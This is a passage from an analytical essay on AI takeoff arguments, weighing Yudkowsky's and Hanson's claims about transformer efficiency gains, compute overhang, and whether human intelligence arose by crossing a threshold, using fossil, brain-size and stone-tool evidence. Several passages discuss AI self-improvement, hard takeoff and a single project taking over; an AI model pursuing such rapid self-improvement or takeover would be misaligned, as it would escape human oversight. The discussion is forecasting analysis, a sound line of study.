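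Most of the other changes they tested saved less than a factor of two each. The transformer's advantage was larger and grew with scale. It needed about an eighth as much computing power as the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher one. At the amounts of computing power typical of 2017, the estimated saving was a factor of 77. Extrapolating to 2023 gave these results:

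| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of the total (on a logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and amount of text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The extrapolation is long, and its result depends heavily on how quickly LSTMs improve with scale. But if it's roughly right, one change in architecture mattered more than all the small improvements to algorithms together, which counts against Hanson. He said in a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that he'd like to see examples of big, "lumpy" innovations, and the transformer looks like one.

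Only part of the 352-fold gain came as a jump. The 77-fold saving at 2017 scale equaled about three years of growth in training computing power, at the 4.1 times a year that Gundlach and colleagues assume. The rest came gradually, as developers used more hardware.

Hardware also contributed the most overall. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that computing power grew ten-million-fold over about a decade, while better algorithms made it about 22,000 times as effective. In powers of ten, computing power contributed seven and algorithms just over four. The transformer's 352-fold gain is about two and a half powers of ten, less than a quarter of the total. So Hanson was right about hardware, although he underrated architecture.

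Hanson's third ingredient, knowledge, is harder to separate, because developers use more text as they make networks larger. Under the balance they adopted in 2022, developers with a hundred times the computing power would train a network ten times as large on ten times as much text. Models have absorbed a vast amount of content this way, but through a general learning method rather than from facts entered by hand, as in Cyc.

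### How fast do algorithms improve?

Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of yearly progress that differ widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a gain of 2.7 times a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 to 6.3.

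Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models on a common scale of ability and looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less training. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), they found that the training needed to reach a given ability fell by a factor of about 6 each year. But they had too little data to tell whether this progress depends on the scale of training.

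Gundlach and colleagues argue that measured progress in algorithms depends on both the scale of the models and the algorithm chosen for comparison. They imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same improvement, which doubles efficiency at every size. The series' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't grow when compared with ordinary transformers. So some of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from using more hardware.

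A new architecture might look unimpressive in small experiments, and its discoverer might need much more hardware to get most of the benefit. That would make a sudden jump from a single insight less likely.

### Is there still a hardware overhang?

Chess is an example of an overhang. In 1997 the supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang*, by hippke, found that a modern chess program can play at Deep Blue's level on a personal computer from 1994. So people already had good enough hardware before Deep Blue won, but nobody knew how to write a program that used it so well. Chess programs improved over many years, so this overhang never caused a sudden jump.

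*Taboo "compute overhang"*, a LessWrong post, points out that the term now has several meanings. One is that developers could quickly make their largest training runs much larger. Another, used by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, is that when someone first develops the software for a powerful AI, there is already enough hardware to run many copies of it. Buying more computing power for training reduces the first kind of overhang but can increase the second.

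On 3 December 2008, Yudkowsky described an AI that its programmers push along and that already uses "huge amounts of available hardware", so that a hundred times more wouldn't be enough for it to take off. He thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree. The part about hardware turned out to be fairly accurate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing power used to train the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year. "Hard Takeoff" had imagined an AI expanding onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes, an increase that would take developers more than five years at this rate.

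Some people concluded that developers should advance AI quickly, so that the best systems always need much of the available hardware and no stockpile builds up. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, rejects this argument. One of its replies is that an AI that needs a large share of the world's hardware might find better algorithms and chip designs, which is self-improvement again. Another, which doesn't depend on self-improvement, is that the developer can use the same hardware to run a great many copies of the AI when training ends.

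devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, put the number at a million or more for a human-level language model. A rough calculation shows why. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per word as running the finished model. If a developer trains a model on 15 trillion words in 100 days, the same hardware could produce about five million words a second, ignoring practical losses. At ten words a second each, that's about half a million copies.

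This overhang doesn't fit well with Yudkowsky's claim about large minds, because half a million copies are many minds rather than one big one. But if each copy was as good as a human researcher, a company with 5,000 researchers would suddenly have a hundred times as many. Even with λ at 0.6, the value used earlier to allow for duplicated effort, the company would do about 16 times as much research.

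But developers already run many copies of their existing models, and a new model can take over hardware an older one was using. The number of capable workers would jump only if the new model could do a job the old one couldn't do at all. If models get better at the job gradually, the extra copies become useful gradually too.

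## What does the argument claim about human intelligence?

In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky gave human intelligence as one reason to expect a jump in AI. He wrote that human intelligence was a discontinuity even though no early human could redesign a brain. He noted that chimpanzees share about 95% of our DNA, yet humans can do vastly more. He thought this "lightly suggests" that general intelligence has a critical threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful once someone adds the last gear.

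He offered two more pieces of evidence. Human and chimpanzee brains still have much the same large-scale anatomy. And artefacts suddenly became much more sophisticated when the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, appeared a few tens of thousands of years ago. If ability had been rising steadily for millions of years, we might expect tools to have improved steadily too. (Archaeologists disagree about how sudden the change was.)

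In the same passage he gave several reasons to doubt the suggestion. The two lineages have been apart long enough for much complex adaptation, so the gap might have built up through a cascade of smaller changes. If a hundred changes in a row each made our ancestors 7% more able, they would end up nearly 900 times as able. Someone who compared only the first and last brains couldn't tell whether the gain came from many small changes or a single large one.

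He also pointed out that the last gear can't be taken literally. A clockmaker can build a clock that doesn't run until the last gear is added. A brain couldn't have evolved that way, because each change has to help the animals that have it as it spreads. So whatever made the difference was added to a brain that already worked. He suggested that it might have been reflection, meaning a brain's ability to model or control itself.

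The change might instead have been in motivation, with our ancestors already having most of the necessary brainpower and then becoming curious enough to use it differently. In that case Yudkowsky wouldn't expect a similar jump in AI, because programmers can direct a program at whatever they like from the start. He would expect AI to be more effective at earlier stages than human evolution suggests.

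His broadest reservation was that the human case might be "completely inapplicable" to AI that people build. He still offered the example as a light suggestion, and to illustrate how a few final adjustments might turn a fairly good mind into an astonishing one.

### The steps of the argument

Yudkowsky didn't set this out as a list of premises, but the argument seems to need all of the following steps.

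| | Step | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans and chimpanzees differ little in their genes and in the design of their brains. | Geneticists and anatomists can ask whether the differences that matter are small. |
| 2 | Humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees. | Almost nobody disputes this, though people disagree about how to measure it. |
| 3 | The gap opened abruptly, and without self-modification. | Fossils and stone tools may show a gradual build-up. |
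| 4 | The main cause was a change in individual brains. | Hanson gives the credit to accumulated culture. |
| 5 | So a small change in a brain's design can produce a very large gain in ability. | This conclusion fails if any of the steps above it fails. |
| 6 | This happens because of the nature of intelligence, and not because of something peculiar to primates or to natural selection. | The AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that evolution wasn't selecting for technology, whereas engineers select for useful abilities. |
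| 7 | AI builders have a threshold of this kind ahead of them. | They may have passed it already, or may approach it gradually. |
| 8 | So AI could jump after a small further improvement, even if it can't improve itself. | This conclusion needs steps 5, 6 and 7. |

The 95% figure supports the first step less than it seems to. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky put the human genome at 750 megabytes and guessed that at least 90% of it was junk. Five percent of the genome is about 37 megabytes. If 90% of that is junk, and half of the remaining changes happened in the chimpanzee lineage, almost two megabytes of useful changes happened in the human lineage, about as much text as three or four novels. Yudkowsky conceded in the debate that the percentage might mislead, because the differences probably affect the brain more than the rest of the body.

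Similar anatomy is better evidence because it concerns the brain itself. But it only covers what anatomists can see, and brains that look alike could still work differently, just as two computers that look identical inside can run very different programs.

### What would a threshold add?

If the argument is right, an AI's ability could jump before the AI starts improving itself. Suppose a laboratory makes one modest improvement to an AI every month. For five years each improvement adds a few per cent to the AI's ability, and then the sixty-first multiplies it by ten. The laboratory has kept working at the same pace, and the AI hasn't contributed to its own design. Ability jumps only because, at that point, a small change in design makes a large difference to it.

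Crossing a threshold could also start a loop of self-improvement if it made an AI good enough at AI research. Pulling out the control rod started Fermi's chain reaction in a similar way.

A jump that is sudden by the standards of evolution can still take thousands of years. Yudkowsky bases his expectation that a takeoff would be over in hours or months on his other arguments, about the speed of computers and of self-improvement.

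### "Surprised by Brains"

Yudkowsky published the dialogue "Surprised by Brains" nine days before "Hard Takeoff". Its two speakers have watched the universe up to the time when hominins begin to talk, but have never noticed an intelligence, including their own. The Believer expects brains and language to lead to an era of deliberate design. The Skeptic takes this to mean that brains might be 50% faster than natural selection. The Believer means a thousand times faster, with whole machines designed within centuries.

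The Skeptic sensibly objects that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing what the Believer predicts, and that a hand axe is much less impressive than a dividing cell. The Skeptic also argues that brains can't build proteins because they have no ribosomes (the parts of a cell that assemble proteins). The Believer can only answer that the brains will think of a way.

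The Skeptic also argues that if chimpanzees share 95% of the hominins' genome, they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. Even if they're worse at everything, the Skeptic adds, comparative advantage implies that hominins should trade with them. The Believer replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than anything the chimpanzee can offer in return is worth.

Asked why, the Believer admits that it's a good question and offers several guesses:

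- Learning might earn compound interest while a young brain matures.
- A slightly better ability to form abstractions might let a mind search for solutions much faster.
- A brain powerful enough to control itself might start a feedback loop.
- Thinking might have a critical threshold, so that one missing gear separates walking from flying.
- Hominins might have started on a long series of genetic changes, each of which paid off, while chimpanzees hadn't.

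The Believer adds that all of these might be true and multiply one another.

Even the Believer is meant to look far too cautious. He predicts that in a billion years brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in only ten years. He also thinks that as little as a million years might pass between the invention of accurate records and machines as complicated as cells, though writing is only about five thousand years old.

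Yudkowsky's dialogue is a good reply to anyone who thinks that nothing can happen faster than it has happened before, or that 95% of the DNA should give 95% of the ability. But he wrote it already knowing that the Believer was right. He could have written a similar dialogue about Cyc, Lenat's store of hand-entered facts, in which the Believer expected Cyc to start learning rapidly once it had enough facts, and the Skeptic would have been right. In 2011 Yudkowsky said that Cyc was supposed to "go foom" and hadn't.

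The Believer's guesses include both a threshold and a cascade, so the dialogue also doesn't favour one over the other. It begins with hominins who can already talk, so it doesn't address how quickly their brains reached that point.

Hanson drew a different lesson in the comments. Species can hardly exchange genes, so an improvement in hominin brains could spread only if hominins did. Humans can copy one another's ideas, which limits the advantage of whoever has an idea first. He asked what would stop AIs from copying one another's improvements in the same way. Yudkowsky had replied that humans, at least, couldn't install a better brain algorithm that an AI had found. That is a reason to expect AIs to outpace people, but it doesn't suggest that one AI would outpace the rest.

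### Why Yudkowsky didn't rest his case on the threshold

Hanson had complained that new theories are easy to invent, and argued that people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future. Yudkowsky replied on 4 December, in "Underconstrained Abstractions", that he could have rested his case on the threshold of human intelligence alone. This would have made the argument simpler and made it sound like verified history, but he thought it would be misleading because several explanations can fit the same history.

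His example was Moore's Law. The number of transistors on a chip might depend on time, on the work of researchers who think at a certain speed, or on investment, which has grown even faster than the chips have improved and so has had diminishing returns. All of these explanations fit the record. But suppose computers had been doing the research, and had thought faster with each new chip. This would have changed the rate of progress a great deal if it depends on how fast researchers think, but not if it depends only on time.

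Human origins present the same difficulty, because we can't tell from the outcome alone what caused it. A threshold, a cascade or a change in motivation could each explain why humans reached the Moon and chimpanzees didn't, but each would give AI builders reason to expect something different.

Yudkowsky still drew one lesson from human evolution in this post, that natural selection hadn't run into diminishing returns on brain size or genetic complexity. Hanson asked whether any published research had found this, and Yudkowsky didn't know of any. He argued that a human brain is only four times as large as a chimpanzee's, not a thousand times. Brain-related genes had been under stronger selection in our lineage, but he didn't think the selection was anywhere near a thousand times stronger. He considered this good enough for his purpose. Hanson replied that a factor of four was "far from sufficient"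 to rule out diminishing returns.

Hanson was right about this, as a simple example shows. Suppose a brain gains one unit of ability each time it doubles in size. These are diminishing returns, because each unit needs twice as much extra brain as the last. A fourfold increase in size would then add two units. If two units separate a chimpanzee from a human, we'd see the brain sizes that we do see. To rule out diminishing returns, we would need to measure the gain in ability separately from brain size, on a scale that covers both species.

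The factor of four does rule out the more extreme possibility that every noticeable gain in intelligence requires a hundred times as much brain, because humans couldn't exist if it did.

### Chimpanzees in the 2011 debate

By the live debate of June 2011, the example of human intelligence had become more prominent. Yudkowsky asked whether the next great change would look more like the rise of human intelligence or more like the Industrial Revolution. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson summarizes six reasons Yudkowsky gave for thinking that powerful insights into the architecture of minds remain undiscovered. Two of them are that humans have completely dominated chimpanzees and that chimpanzees can't work as scientists in human society.

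Hanson attributed human dominance to culture. On chimpanzees' inability to do science, he pointed out that people of low intelligence can't work at the top of society either, and nobody has reason to think they lack a special part of the brain. Chimpanzees can't even do simple jobs for which they seem clever enough. He thought this was because most animals won't take orders, and people have domesticated only a few species.

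Yudkowsky then asked whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists. Hanson said they could do a lot, and that many roles in a laboratory don't require much intelligence. His reply doesn't really answer the question, which was about making discoveries.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that 90% of a human design wouldn't give you 90% of a scientist, just as dialling 90% of his phone number correctly doesn't reach 90% of him. But an all-or-nothing result like this can come either from a jump in ability or from a small improvement that crosses a threshold. A high jumper who improves from 1.99 to 2.01 metres goes from failing at a two-metre bar to clearing it, although the jumper's ability has risen by only 1%. If science has a similar threshold, the difference between success and failure doesn't show that intelligence jumped.

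A bar of that kind could still matter a great deal with AI. If a 1% improvement lets a system do AI research without help, the consequences might be enormous. But people who tracked its underlying ability would have seen it approaching the bar, which they couldn't have done if the ability itself had jumped.

By 2011 Yudkowsky had also dropped his earlier doubt. He called human intelligence the last layer of icing on the cake, and said five million years was too short for major changes to the brain's architecture. He traced its history in the air as a flat line, a sharp vertical rise and another flat line. In 2008 he had said that the same period left time for a good deal of complex adaptation. The two statements are compatible, since many small adaptations don't require a new architecture, but in 2011 he stressed how little time there had been.

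He still acknowledged that he was reasoning from one example. He said he expected one AI project to cross the threshold of intelligence much as chimpanzees crossed it and became humans, but immediately added that this wasn't evolutionarily accurate.

Hanson granted, for the sake of argument, that some change in the brain's architecture had made culture possible, and asked how many more changes like that remained to be found. That question can't be answered from the human case alone. He thought a takeover by one small project would need a whole series of such changes, while Yudkowsky thought it would need only one or two.

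### Did growing brains mean rising returns?

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky turned from the gap between species to the growth of brains over time. A body can use its energy for the brain, the immune system or anything else that helps it survive and reproduce. If extra energy helped more in the immune system than in the brain, natural selection would favour individuals whose bodies shifted some energy from the brain to the immune system. Over time, the last unit of energy used in each part of the body should therefore contribute about equally to survival and reproduction.

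The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Yudkowsky imagined a mutation that lets it do the same thinking with 19%. If more thinking would bring little benefit, the brain should then shrink and the body should save the energy. But hominin brains grew, so he inferred that better ways of thinking had made additional brain more valuable than before. This resembles what economists call the Jevons paradox, in which cheaper light, for example, can lead people to buy so much more of it that they spend more in total.

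A small model makes the inference easier to check. Let s be the size of the brain. Suppose the benefit of thinking is a × ln(s), where ln is the natural logarithm, and the cost in energy is c × s. The benefit of a little more brain is then a/s, and its cost is c. The best size is where these are equal, which gives

s = a/c

If better algorithms quadruple *a*, the best brain size quadruples too. This matches the paper's argument, but for any given set of algorithms, the model has diminishing returns at every brain size. Returns have risen only in the sense that the whole curve is higher. The paper doesn't claim more than this. Yudkowsky wrote that we can infer very little from the growth of brains about how much ability a larger brain would add if the algorithms stayed the same.

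In the model, brains could also grow for other reasons. If richer food cut c to a quarter of its value, the best brain size would be four times as large without any improvement in thinking. The parameter a could also rise if cleverness became more useful in winning mates, so that a small gain in ability brought a large gain in offspring. The paper considers this last possibility and accepts that it would weaken the evidence about AI, since an AI working on a scientific problem gets no such bonus for being slightly better than its rivals.

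Yudkowsky also noted that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, and that some people have larger heads than others without endangering their mothers at birth. So selection for bigger brains can't have been strong very recently. He also acknowledged that thinking well is different from having many children, since the mathematician John von Neumann, his usual example of extreme intelligence, had one child.

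### A threshold, or just no slowdown?

The paper's other evidence is the pace of human evolution. Roughly 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and roughly another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky argued that progress should have slowed if each improvement had been much harder than the last, but brain size rose at a steady or somewhat increasing rate.

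One objection is that selection might have become more intense. As hominins did more with their brains, brains would have mattered more in competition between them. Progress could then have continued at the same rate even if each improvement was harder to achieve. Yudkowsky accepted that selection on brains had almost certainly increased, but thought there was a limit to how far this could hide diminishing returns. A mutation that gives an advantage of s (a fraction, such as 0.03 for 3%) has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a whole population. If it does, it takes about 2 × ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size.

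| Advantage | Chance of spreading | Time to spread among 500,000 individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 generations |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 26,000 generations |

At 25 years a generation, 26,000 generations is about 650,000 years. Many mutations can spread at the same time, but a mutation that helps only in combination with another has to wait until the other is common. So the changes that built the human brain can't all have had tiny benefits. This limit is sound, but it applies to the number of surviving offspring, not directly to intelligence.

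However, this reply weakens the original claim. If selection on brains was very intense, human brains may have changed a great deal, in ways that anatomists can't easily see. A large gap in ability would then result from a large amount of improvement. That would contradict the argument's premise that the biological difference was small, and no threshold would be needed to explain the gap. Yudkowsky recognized this, writing that stronger selection should mainly make us suspect merely proportional returns, and that we therefore can't confidently conclude that improvements became easier as brains got better.

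The 2013 paper mostly defends a weaker claim than "Hard Takeoff" does. A threshold means that ability rose sharply after a small change. The paper argues that improvement didn't get much harder on the way to human level, which would also be true if ability had risen smoothly. This supports the view that self-improvement would keep going, but gives much less support to the idea of a jump without self-improvement.

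He also argued that if improvement had become much harder, other species should have nearly caught up with us. Many species are poisonous, for instance, and none has taken over by having far better poison. But Neanderthals and Denisovans were close competitors of *Homo sapiens* for most of its history.

The paper also considers Hanson's question about further thresholds. Humans may have gained most of their advantage when they became able to pass on knowledge, a threshold that can be crossed only once. Yudkowsky replied that humans may have only just crossed it, since we pass on ideas slowly, in words, while AIs might copy whole skills from one to another. He acknowledged that going from no sharing of knowledge to a little might matter far more than going from a little to a lot, but he found it hard to believe that such a young species had already crossed every important threshold. That seems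 reasonable, but it's a judgement about what is likely, and he didn't derive it from the fossil record.

He was more confident about the step from evolution to engineering. If engineers needed eighty years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, because they would already have built nearly everything required. He allowed that he could be wrong if engineers matched the abilities of *Homo erectus* with a machine that worked quite differently, since its methods might not extend to what *Homo sapiens* can do.

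### The claim in 2025

The companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents the threshold in human evolution as a fact. Its page *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* states that primate brains "crossed a critical threshold" and that an outside observer wouldn't have noticed. According to this account, human brains have no extra module for being very smart, and a smooth path leads from brains like a chimpanzee's to brains like ours. It would be hard to tell from the brains alone which kind could produce a society that walks on the Moon.

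This version no longer includes the missing gear, which is an improvement, since Yudkowsky had always said it couldn't be literal. The sharp change is now in what the brains can achieve, not in how they're built. But that makes it harder to tell whether intelligence itself increased suddenly or rose smoothly past some threshold, as in the high jumper example. For example, a society that can pass on knowledge might reach the Moon after its members' brains had improved gradually.

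The same page's answer to whether AI will cross thresholds of its own is "Who knows!" A second page, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, is less neutral and says that if this can happen with humans, it can probably happen with AI. It also says that nobody knows exactly what happened in humans, or how far away the thresholds for AI are. In 2008 Yudkowsky doubted both whether a threshold explained the human case and whether the human case applied to machines at all. Doubts about AI remain, but they are now mostly about where its thresholds are and when it will reach them.

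The role of brain size in the argument has also changed. The website suggests that AI might need only a model three or four times larger, like the step from chimpanzee brains to human ones, or might need an entirely different architecture. In 2013, Yudkowsky gave size a much smaller role. He argued that if making an *Australopithecus* brain four times larger had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have done so much sooner, because natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly.

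## Did human intelligence appear suddenly?

Researchers cannot test our ancestors' intelligence directly, so they infer how quickly it arose from skulls, stone tools, ornaments, DNA and population size. These changed at different times and at very different speeds.

Yudkowsky's two examples also cover very different lengths of time. The human and chimpanzee lineages split more than six million years ago, whereas the Cro-Magnons reached Europe only around 45,000 years ago. A change that took 100,000 years would look like a vertical line on a chart that starts at the split, but it would last more than twice as long as the whole period since the Cro-Magnons reached Europe.

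### How quickly did brains grow?

The brain almost fills the skull, so the space inside a fossil skull gives a good idea of the brain's size. The averages below are approximate, and some are based on very few skulls.

| Group | Approximate date | Typical volume |
|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus* (one skull) | 7 million years ago | 365 ml |
| *Australopithecus afarensis*, Lucy's species | 3.3 million years ago | 445 ml |
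| *Homo habilis*, an early *Homo* | 1.9 million years ago | 610 ml |
| Early African *Homo erectus* | 1.7 million years ago | 850 ml |
| Later *Homo erectus* in China | 600,000 years ago | 1,050 ml |
| *Homo heidelbergensis*, a possible ancestor of Neanderthals | 500,000 years ago | 1,230 ml |
| Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* | Last 100,000 years | 1,350 to 1,500 ml |

According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, the average rose from about 350 ml in the earliest hominins to a peak of 1,499 ml in *Homo sapiens*, over some seven million years. That's a little more than two doublings, or one every 3.3 million years. (Yudkowsky's post gave a fivefold increase in five million years, which is rather too fast.)

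Most of the growth in brain volume came late. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives a volume of 450 ml for *Australopithecus* and 1,350 to 1,500 ml for Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* three million years later. On these figures, brain volume doubled about every 1.8 million years. The earlier rise from 350 to 450 ml took about four million years, and at that rate volume would take 11 million years to double. So growth became about six times as fast, but even the faster rate would add only half a millilitre to a 1,300 ml brain in a thousand years.

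Averages like these could hide jumps. The table shows brains growing by 40% between *Homo habilis* and early *Homo erectus*, in perhaps 200,000 years. But the skulls from Dmanisi in Georgia, which are about 1.8 million years old, range from roughly 550 to 730 ml and fill much of that gap. Brains might have grown steadily within each species, or each species might have stayed much the same until a bigger-brained one branched off and replaced it. Biologists call this second pattern, with its long stability and short bursts of change, *punctuated equilibrium*.

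Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, tested these possibilities on 285 fossil skulls. (Encephalization is growth of the brain relative to the body.) They split each fossil's age into the average age of its species and how much older or younger the fossil was than that average. If brains had grown only when new species formed, later species would have larger brains, but later members of the same species wouldn't.

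They found instead that later members of a species tended to have larger brains than earlier ones. Once the analysis allowed for this and for body size, neither how long ago a species lived, on average, nor the number of times its lineage had branched predicted its brain size. New species kept the gains of the old ones, partly because species with bigger bodies also had bigger brains. Brain size increased faster within later species, and fastest within Neanderthals.

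The main weakness is the data on body size. For 184 of the 285 skulls, nobody has found bones from which to estimate the individual's weight, so Püschel and colleagues drew a weight at random from the range for its species. They repeated the analysis a thousand times with different weights, dates, species labels and family trees, and tried many other ways of treating the data, but the result did not change substantially. However, the fossils of a single species can be hundreds of thousands of years apart, so a burst of growth that lasted 20,000 years would probably look like part of a trend.

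*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* argues instead that the rise wasn't smooth and that brain volume often stayed level for long periods, both in particular regions and across Africa, Asia and Europe. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution*, and Püschel and colleagues both found that growth sped up. So specialists disagree about how smooth the rise was, but none of these accounts has one large jump that separates humans from everything before them.

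Brain volume is an imperfect guide to ability, though. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago, made stone tools with a brain of around 430 ml. *Homo naledi*, which lived in southern Africa while Neanderthals lived in Europe, had a brain of 465 to 610 ml. Human brains have shrunk slightly since their peak, while technology has advanced enormously. Skulls also can't show changes in the brain's wiring. The evidence from brain volume gives no sign of a sudden change in intelligence, but it doesn't rule one out.

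### Three million years of stone tools

Stone tools are closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, because they show what hominins could do. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) gives dates for the main African finds. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are 3.3 million years old. From about 2.9 million years ago, hominins made Oldowan tools by striking sharp flakes from stones they held in the hand. Acheulean hand axes, which were flaked on both faces, appeared about 1.75 million years ago. By 400,000 to 300,000 years ago, some toolmakers were shaping a stone in advance so that a single blow would remove a flake of the form they wanted.

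More than a million years passed between the first Oldowan tools and the first hand axes, and another million before the next major change. Key describes the transitions as gradual and overlapping. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap in the Oldowan record long enough to suggest that hominins forgot how to make tools and had to reinvent them.

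Cumulative culture is knowledge that people pass on and add to over generations, until it exceeds what one person could invent. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) measured the complexity of each way of making a stone tool by counting the different steps that archaeologists can identify from the tools and waste. Their list of 33 possible steps, published in *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools* (2023), includes turning the stone between blows, heating it to make it easier to flake, and pressing a flake off instead of striking it.

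They also needed to know how complex a tool could be without cumulative culture, so they looked at chimpanzees and modern experiments. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige 2022), an earlier version of the work, gives some of these baselines. Chimpanzees at Taï in Côte d'Ivoire crack nuts with a hammer and an anvil, which counts as two steps. Chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo take five steps to make brush-tipped probes for catching termites, and a sixth to renew the brush. In one experiment, a person struck flakes from randomly chosen places on a stone, without planning a tool. This still produced a sequence of five steps, including what looked like careful preparation of the stone. The published study also used tools made by inexperienced people.

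ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the results:

| Period | Steps in a sequence | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1 to 6 | Within it |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 | Overlaps it and slightly exceeds it |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 | Mostly well above it |

The longest sequence therefore gained one step in more than a million years, then eleven in the last 600,000. By this measure there was a discontinuity, but it was very slow and began long before *Homo sapiens*.

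The date in the table is less certain than it looks. In 2022 Paige concluded that hominins had passed the baselines by about 1.8 million years ago, three times as long ago. The longest known sequence from that time had seven steps, one more than a termite probe. Paige and Perreault (2024) looked for when tools became *significantly* more complex than the baseline, and one extra step wasn't enough. In 2022 Paige also estimated a 90% probability that new steps started to accumulate faster sometime between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. When he counted kinds of tool instead of steps, he couldn't rule out a steady rate over the entire record.

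The sample is also small. Paige had 12 sequences from before about 800,000 years ago and 28 from between then and the end of the last ice age. A bigger sample is more likely to include an unusually long sequence, which could make the later period look more inventive than it was. However, the typical sequence also doubled in length between these periods, from five steps to ten, which a bigger sample wouldn't be expected to cause. The dataset has no entries from Asia, South America or West Africa, and the method can't include tools of wood or fibre, which rarely survive.

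The result also depends on the definition of complexity. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* looks at how deeply actions are nested, as when thinning a hand axe requires removing a flake, which first requires preparing an edge. By this measure, Acheulean toolmaking was considerably more complex than Oldowan toolmaking. An important increase in nesting may therefore have come more than a million years before the sharp increase in the number of steps.

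The most useful comparison for the claim about Cro-Magnons is between *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals. Paige found a median of 10 steps in 11 stone toolmaking sequences from *Homo sapiens* before the end of the ice age, and a median of 10.5 in six from Neanderthals or *Homo heidelbergensis*. The complexity of their stone tools therefore gives no sign that *Homo sapiens* had crossed a threshold that Neanderthals hadn't, though a comparison of so few examples could easily have missed a moderate difference.

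### Was there a revolution 50,000 years ago?

Yudkowsky's claim about the Cro-Magnons repeated what many archaeologists had believed. The change looks dramatic in Europe, where Neanderthals lived for hundreds of thousands of years and left few ornaments. Within several thousand years of arriving, the Cro-Magnons had produced cave paintings, ivory figurines, flutes and finely made bone tools.

Richard Klein, a Stanford archaeologist, gave the best-known argument that the cause was a change in the brain. In *Archeology and the Evolution of Human Behavior* (2000), he argued that people in Africa who had modern skeletons more than 100,000 years ago still behaved much like Neanderthals. At sites on the South African coast, they hunted docile eland more often than dangerous buffalo and caught hardly any fish. They also collected larger tortoises and shellfish than later people did, which suggests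 that their population was smaller. According to Klein, art, ornaments, fishing and rapidly changing tool styles all became common around 50,000 years ago, and modern humans spread out of Africa.

Klein thought that a genetic mutation had probably reorganised the brain at about this time, perhaps by making fully modern language possible. His hypothesis is the closest thing in archaeology to Yudkowsky's last gear. Such a mutation would explain why people looked modern long before they seemed to act modern, and why they then spread so quickly. But researchers can't confirm it from skulls, because brain size didn't increase.

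Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks replied in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000), a review of African archaeology. They argued that researchers had treated the European record as if it were the history of the whole species. In Africa, the supposed signs of modernity appeared tens or hundreds of thousands of years earlier, and at different times. They dated blades, grindstones and pigment processing to about 280,000 years ago, shellfish gathering and long-distance exchange to about 140,000, and barbed bone points to about 90,000. They concluded that people in Africa had developed these behaviors gradually and later carried them to Europe.

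Klein questioned some of these dates and thought the early examples were too rare to count for much. But further discoveries strengthened the case against him. Archaeologists at Blombos Cave in South Africa found engraved pieces of ochre and shell beads about 75,000 years old. Tarlach, in *Radical Revision To Timeline Of Human Behavior Evolution*, reports on worked ochre and smaller, more precise tools from Olorgesailie in Kenya, about 300,000 years old. *‘Behavioral modernity’ as a process, not an event, in the human niche* argues that members of our genus have used symbols and complex thought since about 400,000 to 300,000 years ago.

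*The revolution that still isn't* (Scerri and Will, 2023) argues that a steady build-up across Africa doesn't fit the evidence very well either. Scerri and Will reviewed the archaeological record region by region and found that innovations appeared at different times in different places and lasted for different periods. Some regions changed little for long stretches. They found no moment when a full set of modern behaviors arrived, and nothing that matched a simple change in the brain. In their view, people had similar mental capacities throughout, and how they used them depended heavily on population size and how well groups were connected.

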